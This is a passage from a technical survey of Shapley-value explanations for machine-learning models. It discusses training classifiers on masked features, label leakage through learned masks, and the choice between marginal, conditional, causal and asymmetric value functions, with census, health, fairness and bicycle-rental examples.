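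A single classifier can replace all 2^d models if it is trained on inputs with randomly hidden features. The training procedure is the same as for a surrogate, except that the target is the label instead of a trained model's output. The program must draw each coalition S independently of the example. People then use this classifier itself to make predictions.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the best possible classifier under this training outputs p(y | x_S), the true probability of each label y given the visible features. The expected log-likelihood, which training tries to maximise, is

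sum over S of P(S) × E[ log q(y | x_S) ]

where q is the classifier's prediction. The drawing of S has nothing to do with the case, so each expectation runs over the whole population and not over some special group of cases. Each term is then an ordinary prediction problem with a fixed set of features, and its solution is p(y | x_S). If the classifier is flexible enough to solve all of these problems at once, the sum is at its maximum.

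*Knockout* (2024) uses the same training method and states the two conditions the method requires. The draw of S must be independent of both the features and the label, and the placeholder must be a value that the feature never takes. When every feature is hidden, the ideal output is the overall frequency of each label.

One network may still do worse than many specialised ones. Jethani and colleagues checked this on three simulated datasets with 11 features, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. They tested both approaches on subsets selected by four explanation methods, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two classes. The single network was always slightly worse, by up to 0.027 on one dataset and by no more than 0.005 on the other two. These are averages over many cases, so individual scores may differ by more,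 and the results may not hold for problems with many more features.

With a classifier of this kind, v(S) is the model's own output, so it matters less whether it is also a good estimate of something else. Suppose the label equals the first feature, and the trained network outputs 0.8 instead of 0.9 when given only that the second feature is 1. A surrogate with this error would misrepresent the model it is meant to explain. For the masked classifier, however, 0.8 is the model's actual output, so (0.35, 0.15) are the exact Shapley values of a slightly flawed classifier, provided its other scores are correct. The drawback is that if the classifier behaves strangely on partial inputs, the attributions will be strange too.

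The method's main limitation is that it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained. Olsen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they wanted methods that can explain any model after training.

### Masks that give away the label

The condition that S is drawn without looking at the case is easy to break. Suppose the label equals the first feature, and a program hides that feature only in cases where it is 1. The network will soon learn that a hidden first feature means a label of 1. For the input (1,1) it then outputs 1 for every coalition, including the empty one:

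v(∅) = v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1,2}) = 1

Both features get an attribution of zero, because the pattern of hidden features has already given the answer away.

Nobody would write such a program on purpose, but a neural network can learn the trick during training. Some explanation methods train two networks together. The first, called the selector, receives the whole input and selects which features to reveal. The second predicts the label from the revealed features. The training rewards accurate predictions and, in many versions, small selections. This is meant to teach the selector to reveal the most important features.

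Jethani and colleagues trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let it reveal a single pixel per image. It classified 96% of the images correctly. The value of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose. When the same pixels were given to a classifier trained with independently drawn masks, accuracy fell to 11.4%, hardly better than guessing. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the training objective favours this kind of encoding. If the label is a deterministic function of the input, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises larger selections, the optimal solution reveals at most one feature.

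The two networks can also together learn to leave out a feature that matters. In the simulated data, one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. When the selector reveals the inputs of the formula that applies, the second network can infer from that selection which formula it is, so the selector can omit the deciding feature. L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset.

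As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predicting network on independently drawn masks, so that network never learns the selector's code. REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, and its accuracy on digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% in the re-scoring. The re-scoring favours REAL-X, because its selector learned from a network trained in the same way as the re-scoring network. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by how well one could diagnose an enlarged heart from them. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the runner-up.

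In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) work out exactly which masks are safe. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the classifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | first feature = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second feature = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | second feature = 0 |
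| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Given only that the first feature is 1, labels 1 and 2 are equally likely. But under this scheme, the classifier receives the first feature only when the label is 2. Each of the four patterns identifies a single label, so the classifier is always right, even though 62.5% of the values are hidden.

A mask leaks nothing about the label or the hidden values if and only if its probability depends only on the values it reveals, so it doesn't have to be completely independent of the input. A program may choose each feature to reveal based on the values it has already revealed, much as a doctor orders tests based on earlier results, but it may not base a choice on a value that it then keeps hidden. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that REAL-X reduces the effects of leakage without removing the cause, because its selector still sees the whole input. Computing Shapley values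 requires a score for every coalition, so there is no reason to let a selector choose the training masks.

Gaps in real data can leak as well. *NeuMiss networks* (2020) writes the best prediction from incomplete data as

E[ Y | M, X_observed ]

where M is the pattern of missing values. M drops out if the gaps are unrelated to everything else, but it carries information in the earlier hospital example, where doctors skip a test for healthy-looking patients. A developer who wants to hide features at random in such records should therefore use two placeholders, one for tests that nobody ordered and one for results hidden during training. With a single placeholder, the classifier would mix up the two meanings.

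Even after sound training, the label can leak if someone selects features to support the predicted class. Suppose half the facts about a loan applicant point to repayment and half to default, and the classifier narrowly predicts repayment. An explanation that keeps only the facts with the highest attributions for repayment will make the prediction look much more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that attribution methods can have this effect. The effect makes it harder to interpret tests that score an explanation by keeping the highest-ranked features.

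### Connect Four with hidden colours

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained neural networks to play Connect Four with the colours of the pieces sometimes hidden. In this game, two players take turns dropping pieces of their own colour into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. The features were the colours of the pieces. The input always included which squares were occupied, so the networks could make legal moves even with every colour hidden.

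The networks learned by playing against themselves. On each turn, the program drew a random percentage between zero and a fixed maximum, then hid the colours of that percentage of the pieces, chosen at random. Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents, with maximums of 0%, 50% and 100%. They tested each agent, with all colours visible, against a tree search, which picks moves by simulating many continuations of the game. The table gives each agent's win rate over 1,000 games per setting and how many moves it predicted correctly in a perfectly played 41-move game.

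| Colours hidden in training | 500 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 2,000 simulations | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 39 |
| Up to 50% | 0.793 | 0.660 | 0.497 | 39 |
| Up to 100% | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 29 |

Hiding colours during training made the agents considerably weaker, even though they could see everything in these games. Wäldchen and colleagues still considered the 50% agent a capable player, and none of them managed to beat it. Some of the gap may be due to chance in training, since they report only one agent of each kind. Longer training or a larger network might also have narrowed it.

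#### Scoring the pieces

To explain the move the agent preferred with all colours visible, Wäldchen and colleagues defined v(S) as the probability the agent gave to that move when it knew only the colours in S. They estimated Shapley values by drawing random orders of the pieces, with about 26,500 samples per value. According to their formula, this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%. The formula assumes that the sampled differences span a range of 1, but the difference between two probabilities can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the bound should be 0.02, which is still small.

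The 50% agent was trained only on boards with at most half the colours hidden. Its Shapley values were therefore estimated by sampling only orders in which at least half the pieces came before the one being scored. The resulting "partial Shapley values" satisfy every axiom except efficiency. For example, if v is 1 when at least half the colours are known and 0 otherwise, each piece gets zero, although efficiency requires the values to sum to 1.

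The test of the values used 500 boards from games the agent played against itself, on which it was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The correct answer was the three pieces that the move completed into a line of four. At least two of the three highest-ranked pieces were correct on at least 75% of the boards. The results were best when sampling stopped with half the colours hidden. Continuing to an empty board made them worse, even for the agent trained on boards with up to 100% of the colours hidden.

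Wäldchen and colleagues report that several simpler heuristics, which trace the network's output back through its layers, found the decisive pieces far more reliably than Shapley sampling did. One of them was DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that compares the input with baselines instead of hiding features. Sampling error of 0.02 is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the weakness probably lies in v or in the test. The test assumes that the agent chose the move because of those three pieces. That is plausible when the move wins the game, but the agent might have been confident for other reasons.

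They also ran a tournament between the heuristics, with 1,000 games per pairing. Each heuristic chose which half of the colours the 50% agent would see before its next move, so a heuristic that picked useful pieces won more games. DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation, which both work backwards through the network, tied for first place with a search for the pieces that best preserved the agent's decision.

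#### Why the agent guessed

Even the agent trained with up to 100% of the colours hidden chose moves almost at random on many boards with more than half the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because the agent learned to choose good moves and there may be no best move to learn without the colours.

Suppose two moves each win half the time, given what the agent can see. The agent will win equally often whether it always plays the first, always plays the second, or tosses a coin. Its probability for the first move can therefore be 1, 0 or 0.5, and v takes whichever value training happened to produce. The training included a small reward for spreading probability over several moves, but it was too weak to determine that value.

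A value network, which estimates the chance of winning, doesn't have this problem, because its loss is lowest when it outputs 50% in the same position. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore suggest Q-learning, which trains an agent to estimate how good each move is. For classifiers, they suggest an "I don't know" option with a smaller penalty than a wrong answer.

Classifiers trained with the usual log loss arguably have such an option already, because they can output 50%. For every partial input, however few features are present, a single prediction minimizes the expected loss, and that prediction is p(y | x_S). The near-random scores in Connect Four are therefore much more a warning about training a model to act than about training one to estimate probabilities. They also show that feeding partial inputs to a network isn't enough, because the objective has to determine the right output when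 almost every feature is missing.

### Text classifiers and missing words

This training can reduce performance on complete inputs much less than it did in Connect Four. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, applied it to BERT, the language model with a placeholder for hidden words, on six text classification tasks. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words or word fragments. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

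The argument for training the classifier on partial inputs is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from the data. Suppose someone trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the training data for this task, so its score depends largely on the network's random starting values and other technical settings. Every explanation uses that score and therefore partly reflects those settings.

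On a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, training with missing words improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the differences between four ways of deleting words, such as replacing them with the placeholder or cutting them out. Without this training, the choice of method could lower accuracy by several points or more. A developer who trains on partial texts therefore has less reason to worry about how to represent a missing word.

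Training on partial texts also changed the explanations' test scores. On the same task, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would keep the model confident in its prediction. On average, the best sets they found left the ordinary model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, but left the model trained on partial texts 15.4 points less confident. They say the ordinary model looked easier to explain because it behaves erratically on fragments, which makes it easy to find a few words that push its confidence to an extreme.

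They concede that training this way produces a different model from the one the developer would otherwise have had, which is harmless if the developer deploys the new model. They prefer this to training a separate network only for testing explanations, because that network's scores may not reflect how the deployed model works. They also cannot guarantee that the random starting values no longer affect the explanations.

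Hase and colleagues didn't compute Shapley values. They trained their model on complete texts and on texts with at most half the words, but a Shapley value also depends on coalitions with, say, 80% of the words. A developer who wants Shapley values would need to change the masks slightly, so that they hide anywhere from none to all of the words during training.

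## Whether a feature the model ignores should receive credit

In the two-feature example, the marginal expectation gives attributions of (0.5, 0) and the conditional expectation gives (0.3, 0.2). The conditional expectation therefore assigns 40% of the credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. Both calculations are exact, so this credit isn't an estimation error. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* cites researchers who welcomed such credit and others who objected to it.

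### Two dummy axioms

Critics often say that the conditional expectation violates the dummy axiom. Whether it does depends on which function the axiom is about.

In game theory, player i is a dummy if

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S

and *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the same condition for explaining models. Sundararajan and Najmi define a dummy by the model instead. For them, feature i is a dummy if changing its value never changes f, whatever values the other features have. Under either definition, the axiom requires that dummies get zero.

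The second feature in the example is a dummy for f but not for v under the conditional expectation, because v({2}) is 0.9 and v(∅) is 0.5. Its credit of 0.2 therefore doesn't break the game-theoretic axiom, which applies only to dummies for v. No choice of v can break that axiom, because the Shapley value of a player who adds nothing to any coalition is an average of zeros. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom does restrict v. The marginal expectation and all fixed baselines satisfy it, since they use a feature's value only as an input to f. The conditional expectation also uses that value as evidence about other features, so it breaks the axiom when features depend on each other.

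Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the ignored feature gets half the credit. The model is f = y², and the data also contain a feature x. In nearly all rows x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. The input to explain is a rare row with x = 5, y = 5 and an output of 25. No other row has x = 5, so x alone identifies the row, and v({x}) is 25. Each feature gets 11.25.

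Their further claim, that the conditional expectation breaks linearity, is weaker. They add a second model, f = x, and find that y gets 22.5 for the model y², nothing for the model x, and 13.25 for the sum of the two. However, they calculate the 22.5 with y as the only feature and the 13.25 with both features. If both features are included every time, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The example shows that conditional attributions depend on which unused features are on the list. The same happens in the two-feature example, where the first feature gets 0.5 if it is the only one on the list and 0.3 if the second is there too.

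Features that the model does use can also get odd credits. In another of their examples, f = 100x + y, and the rows (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. The model's output rises with y, but the conditional credit of y is about +16 for the input (1,0) and about −8 for (1,1). This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected value of x, which has a hundred times the weight of y in f. Someone who read these credits as a description of f would conclude that raising y lowers the output.

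#### Why uniqueness theorems don't settle it

Because the uniqueness theorem takes v as given, it supports (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.2) equally. Excluding either one requires an axiom that links v to f, such as Sundararajan and Najmi's dummy axiom. But that axiom states that ignored features deserve no credit, which is the point in dispute, so a theorem built on it won't persuade anyone who rejects it. The axiom also permits the marginal expectation, uniform sampling and every possible baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi reach a single method only by fixing the baseline in advance and adding further axioms. *Threading the Needle* starts from different axioms, about how v should depend on both the model and the density of the data, and derives a different unique v. With enough axioms, one can probably make almost any reasonable v unique, so the argument has to be about whether the axioms suit the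 purpose.

### Correlated features and exact copies

The disagreement is sharpest when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the second feature always equals the first. Knowing either one then determines the output, so the conditional v({2}) rises from 0.9 to 1, and the attributions are

φ₁ = 1 − ½ (0.5 + 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The marginal expectation still gives (0.5, 0).

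A model that outputs the first feature, one that outputs the second, and one that outputs their average would behave identically on these data. The conditional expectation gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three. The marginal expectation gives (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), respectively. If the features are readings from two sensors, an engineer needs the marginal figures, because they identify the sensor whose failure would ruin the predictions. If the features are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, it hardly matters which column the model uses, and the equal split seems at least as sensible.

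However, the equal split can make a feature that entirely determines the output look unimportant because the data include copies of it. With nine unused copies of the first feature, the conditional expectation gives each of the ten features a credit of 0.05. These credits still add up to 0.5, so a user who knows which features belong together can recover the total. When features are only partially correlated, there may be no clear groups to add up.

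Real data contain features that are nearly copies of each other. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The data include marital status and a closely related feature called "relationship", with values such as "husband". Averaged over many people, marital status received much more credit than relationship under the marginal expectation, because the network relied on marital status more directly. The two features received equal credit under the conditional expectation.

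Copies can also get no credit at all. Statisticians often measure a feature's importance by how much worse the best possible prediction becomes without it. Removing either copy makes the prediction no worse, because the other remains. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure depends on the goal. Someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting should treat shared information as redundant, but someone interpreting a model may want to divide it among the features that carry it. They study importance across a whole population, but the same distinction applies to single predictions.

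Their own method also gives credit to unused features, so this is not unique to Shapley values. It converts the features into independent ones, measures the importance of each, and passes the credit back to the original features. For linear models with Gaussian features, it reduces to a formula from 1993. If f = x₁ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, as in the two-feature example, the formula assigns 68% of the explained variation to the first feature and 32% to the second, which f does not use.

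### Body mass index in a mortality model

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with health data. They used records of 25,535 people from an American health survey and trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index, then included it as a fifth feature when they explained the predictions.

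Under the marginal expectation, body mass index got zero credit for everyone because its coefficient in the model is zero. Under the conditional expectation, it got some credit, mostly taken from the other four features, because it helps predict waist circumference, for example, and therefore the model's output. When Chen and colleagues explained the same model using only the four features it uses, those features got more credit than they did when body mass index was included.

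The conditional values came from a Gaussian formula with averages and covariances estimated from the survey, so their exact size depends on the Gaussian assumption. The effect itself doesn't depend on it, because any feature that helps to predict the output when some of the others are missing can get conditional credit.

If a model ignores body mass index, telling a doctor that this feature raised a patient's predicted risk could easily lead the doctor to believe, wrongly, that the model uses it. Giving the feature zero credit could also mislead the doctor into thinking that heavier and lighter people get the same predictions on average.

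### Debugging a function and finding proxies

People who debug a model need to know which features it uses, and conditional Shapley values can't show this. Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem with a linear model that predicts diabetes progression. The fitted model used three of the ten available features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven.

Chen and colleagues found that marginal Shapley values have a similar advantage for people who want to change a prediction. They trained a model on a lending website's records to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values, set the top-ranked ones to their averages one after another, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen because the model's log-odds are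 a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The result still fairly illustrates what the marginal values mean, as long as an applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

The best case for crediting unused features comes from fairness audits. Suppose the second feature is ethnicity, a protected trait, and the first is whether the applicant lives in a certain district. A lender has removed ethnicity from the model, so the marginal expectation gives it zero credit. But 90% of people with a 1 for ethnicity get an output of 1, compared with 10% of the others. The conditional credit of 0.2 shows that the model's outputs follow ethnicity through a proxy, which is a permitted feature that carries much of the same information. Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values for finding proxies, although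 they note that a simple analysis of correlations would find them too. Comparing the two groups' average outputs, as above, takes one line of code and doesn't require estimating a conditional distribution.

Sundararajan and Najmi use fairness to argue the opposite. If a law or company policy forbids a model from using a trait, and the model doesn't use it, an auditor who sees conditional credit for the trait may wrongly accuse the developer of using it. Each side is right about a different kind of rule. A rule against using a trait concerns only f, and an auditor can use the marginal expectation to show compliance with it. A rule against outputs that differ between groups concerns both f and the population. An auditor should find out which rule applies before choosing a method.

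Marginal values can also help an auditor find proxies by looking at the credits of the features that the model does use. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a test that trains a second classifier to predict a person's protected trait from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If the second classifier does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if both groups get the same outcomes on average. This could happen, for example, if the model favours a group on one feature and penalises it equally on another.

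An extreme case shows how much the choice of v can matter for such a test. Let f = x₁ − x₂, where both features are exact copies of the trait, so the output is 0 for everyone in the data. The marginal credits are (0.5, −0.5) for people with the trait and (−0.5, 0.5) for people without it, so they reveal the trait perfectly even though it never affects anyone's output. The conditional credits are all zero, even though the model uses both features, because knowing one or both features doesn't change the expected output.

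#### Crediting genes that a model dropped

In science, the model may be only a tool for learning about the world. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response, which they defined as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which keeps few features and tends to pick one from a correlated group, so it can drop a gene that matters and keep one correlated with it. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal credit, because a dropped gene could still get credit through its correlation with a gene the model kept.

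However, Chen and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and found the true genes about as well using marginal credit. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. So a scientist who wants correlated features to share credit can often get this by choosing a suitable model, but someone who has to explain an existing model doesn't have this option.

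Chen and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation is "true to the model" and the conditional expectation "true to the data", and that the choice should depend on the application. They were replying to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which treats the existence of two versions as one reason to doubt the whole approach. The second label is slightly misleading, because the conditional expectation is an average of the model's outputs and so depends on both the model and the data.

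### Asking which feature causes which

Correlation alone may be a poor reason to give credit. If a feature that the model ignores is a cause of a feature that it uses, it contributes to the output in a fairly ordinary sense. If it is only a side effect, it doesn't. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build this distinction into v:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

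This is the model's average output if someone sets the features in S to their values in x and lets this affect the other features. Janzing and colleagues also used the do-operator, but they applied it to the numbers entered into the model, which don't affect one another, and so got the marginal expectation. Heskes and colleagues applied it to the features in the real world, where setting one can change others.

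Suppose the first feature of the example is warm weather, the second is summer, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from the weather alone. Summer causes warm weather, so setting the season to summer would make the weather warm 90% of the time. Then v({2}) = 0.9 and the attributions are (0.3, 0.2). Now suppose the model uses only the season, so that summer is the first feature and warm weather is the second. Warming the air would not change the season, so v({2}) stays at 0.5 and the attributions are (0.5, 0). An unused feature therefore gets causal credit only if it influences a feature that the model uses.

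Causal Shapley values satisfy all the usual axioms for v. Heskes and colleagues' version of the dummy axiom gives a feature zero credit if it contributes neither directly nor indirectly. A feature contributes indirectly by changing the distribution of other features. Under the marginal expectation, fixing one feature never changes the distribution of the others, so it can't include indirect contributions.

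Heskes and colleagues tested the method on records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. A boosted-tree model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, and 6,241 for December 3. Both days had a temperature of about 13 °C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal values were nearly the same for the two days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, and the division differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, because people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. They acknowledge that user studies would have to confirm this.

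### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues had earlier taken a different route to the same goal. They keep the conditional expectation as v but change the orders in which features arrive. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the second feature causes the first, only one order is left:

φ₂ = v({2}) − v(∅) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

φ₁ = v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

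The feature that the model ignores now gets four times as much credit as the one it uses. If the second feature is also an exact copy of the first, the attributions are (0, 0.5), the reverse of the marginal attributions.

Weighting the orders unequally requires giving up the symmetry axiom, but the other three axioms hold for any weighting. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry isn't always desirable. Under the conditional expectation, two features are symmetric when they carry the same information about the output, and the axiom then forces them to share the credit equally. If one feature completely determines the other, a user may prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

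The four possible causal stories for the two-feature example give the following attributions:

| How the features are related | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First causes second | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Second causes first | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| An outside factor causes both | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) |
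| Each influences the other | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) |

When an outside factor causes both features, neither has to come first, so the asymmetric method uses both orders and gives the ordinary conditional values. Heskes and colleagues count this as an error, because setting the second feature would not affect the first. Combining the causal v with the restricted orders avoids it.

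They also found that asymmetric values can change sharply even when the model and the data stay the same. Suppose a model has two independent features and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. For an input with an output of 1, each feature gets 0.25. If someone declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric values become (0, 0.5), while the causal values stay at 0.25 each. This sensitivity is a serious weakness of asymmetric values wherever the direction of an effect is clear but the effect may be negligible.

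#### Sex in the census model, and a test for discrimination

In their census model, Frye and colleagues required age, sex, race and native country to come before the eight other features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value when all orders were allowed, but the largest of any feature under the restricted orders. Sex predicts many of the later features, so when it comes before them, it gets the credit for the information they share. Sex received about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy, which is a larger share than it may seem because 76% of people in the data are in the same income class, leaving little accuracy to divide among the features.

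Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Suppose a university accepts that men and women apply to different departments, but not that gender affects admission in any other way. An auditor can then put department before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, and the gap arose entirely because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, 64% of men and 36% of women got in, and men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. The admission rates were similar, but gender got almost no credit in the first case and clear credit in the second. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

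#### The causal knowledge required

All four rows of the table above describe the same data, so no amount of data on the two features can show which row is correct. Someone has to supply the causal structure, ideally as a complete causal graph, which records every direct influence among the features and any outside factors that affect several of them. Few people have such a graph for a dataset with dozens of features. Even with one, the data may not be enough to calculate the effect of every intervention.

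Heskes and colleagues reduce the requirement to a partial order. The user sorts the features into groups, with causes before effects, and states whether the members of each group influence one another or are related through an outside factor. For the bicycle data, the researchers put the long-term trend first, season second and all weather measurements third. To score a coalition, the program goes through the groups in order and draws the missing features given their causes. If the members of a group influence one another, the program also conditions on the known members of that group. If an outside factor links them, it does not condition on the known members, because setting one member would leave the others unchanged.

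The result is the marginal expectation if all features form one group linked by outside factors, and the conditional expectation if they form one group whose members influence each other. Both expectations can therefore be read as causal claims, and for most datasets neither claim is likely to be quite true. A rough causal order could well be closer to the truth than either. But a wrong order produces wrong credits that look as precise as correct ones, and Frye and colleagues advise users to have an expert check the causal assumptions first.

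### Splitting the credit into two parts

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, propose reporting both kinds of credit so that users don't have to choose between them. They consider the model f = x₁ in two settings. In a court, x₁ is a previous offence, x₂ is race, and the output is the predicted risk of reoffending. The defendant should be able to see that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Here they think obesity deserves credit, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

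Michiels and colleagues split each step of the conditional calculation into two parts. When feature i joins a coalition S, the model part is the change in the average output from entering i's value into f while the other missing features keep the distribution they had given S. The dependence part is the further change from updating that distribution to account for i's value. Unlike the earlier split of causal values by Heskes and colleagues, this method doesn't use a causal graph.

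| Order of arrival | First feature, model part | First feature, dependence part | Second feature, model part | Second feature, dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, then first | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first feature's credit of 0.3 comes entirely from the model, and the second feature's 0.2 comes entirely from the dependence between the two features. A defendant could see that race has a model part of zero. Michiels and colleagues prove that the model part is zero for every feature that f ignores, so it satisfies Sundararajan and Najmi's dummy axiom.

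For features that f does use, the model part is harder to interpret. The first feature's model part is 0.3, compared with 0.5 under the marginal expectation, because in one of the two orders the second feature is added first and receives most of the credit. If the second feature were an exact copy of the first, the model part would fall to 0.25, even though f would be the same. So the model part depends on the data as well as on f. The model parts of all features also don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Someone who wants the marginal values has to compute them separately.

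Michiels and colleagues tested the parts with a linear model of Boston house prices, much as Chen and colleagues had done with loans. When they set the chosen features to their ordinary averages, choosing by the marginal values raised the predicted price most. When they set each chosen feature to its expected value given the features they hadn't changed, choosing by the model parts raised it most. As they point out, both results follow from the formulas for linear models.

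The advice to lose weight in the hospital example also assumes that obesity raises the heart rate, which the method does not show. The dependence part would be 0.2 even if a third factor caused both, and losing weight would then not lower the predicted risk. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but they use correlations because causal knowledge is often missing. A patient who sees the 0.2 can conclude that obesity is informative about the model's output, but would need medical evidence to know whether losing weight would change that output.

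## Whether to query the model on inputs that do not occur

The marginal expectation gives no credit to features the model ignores, but it runs the model on inputs that mix two cases, and some of these combinations never occur. If a medical model uses sex and pregnancy, replacing them independently will produce pregnant men. With ten features and one background row, the 1,024 coalitions can produce 1,024 different inputs, and only the explained case and the background row are certain to be real. The product of marginals creates even more combinations that never occur, although analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated explanations based on it the clearest.

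An input is off-distribution, or off-manifold, if it rarely or never occurs in the data. Training reduces a model's errors on the training cases, so the model's output for a combination of feature values absent from those cases does not affect the training error. That output is a by-product of other things, such as the type of model and its random starting values.

### Two features that always agree

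Take again two binary features that are exact copies, so half the cases are (1,1) and half are (0,0). A model h outputs 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0). Write a for h(1,0) and b for h(0,1), its outputs on the two inputs that never occur. For the input (1,1), the marginal scores are

v(∅) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

v({1}) = ½ × 1 + ½ × a = (1 + a)/2

v({2}) = ½ × 1 + ½ × b = (1 + b)/2

v({1,2}) = 1

and the attributions are

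φ₁ = ½ [ (1 + a)/2 − ½ ] + ½ [ 1 − (1 + b)/2 ] = (1 + a − b)/4

φ₂ = ½ [ (1 + b)/2 − ½ ] + ½ [ 1 − (1 + a)/2 ] = (1 − a + b)/4

They always add up to 0.5, but a and b alone determine how the features share it.

| Model | a | b | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first feature | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copies the second feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outputs 1 only if both features are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
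| Gives a very high score to (1,0) | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |

All four models give the same output on every case in the data, so no test on held-out data could tell them apart. The conditional expectation gives (0.25, 0.25) for exact copies, whatever a and b are. Explanations that depend on inputs like (1,0) can therefore mislead people about how a model behaves on real data.

The problem is milder when the odd combinations are rare. In the two-feature example, suppose the trained model outputs 0.2 instead of 0 for the rare input (0,1). This adds 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 to its mean squared error, which is too little to notice. But the marginal v({2}) rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the second feature's marginal attribution rises from 0 to 0.045. Its conditional attribution rises by only 0.005, because the conditional v({2}) gives (0,1) much less weight.

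### How trained models extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this effect in permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error rises. This also pairs a feature's values with other features from unrelated cases, though it is not a Shapley value. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between the first two features. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Both kinds of model ranked the features correctly when all the features were independent. Linear models ranked them correctly with or without the correlation.

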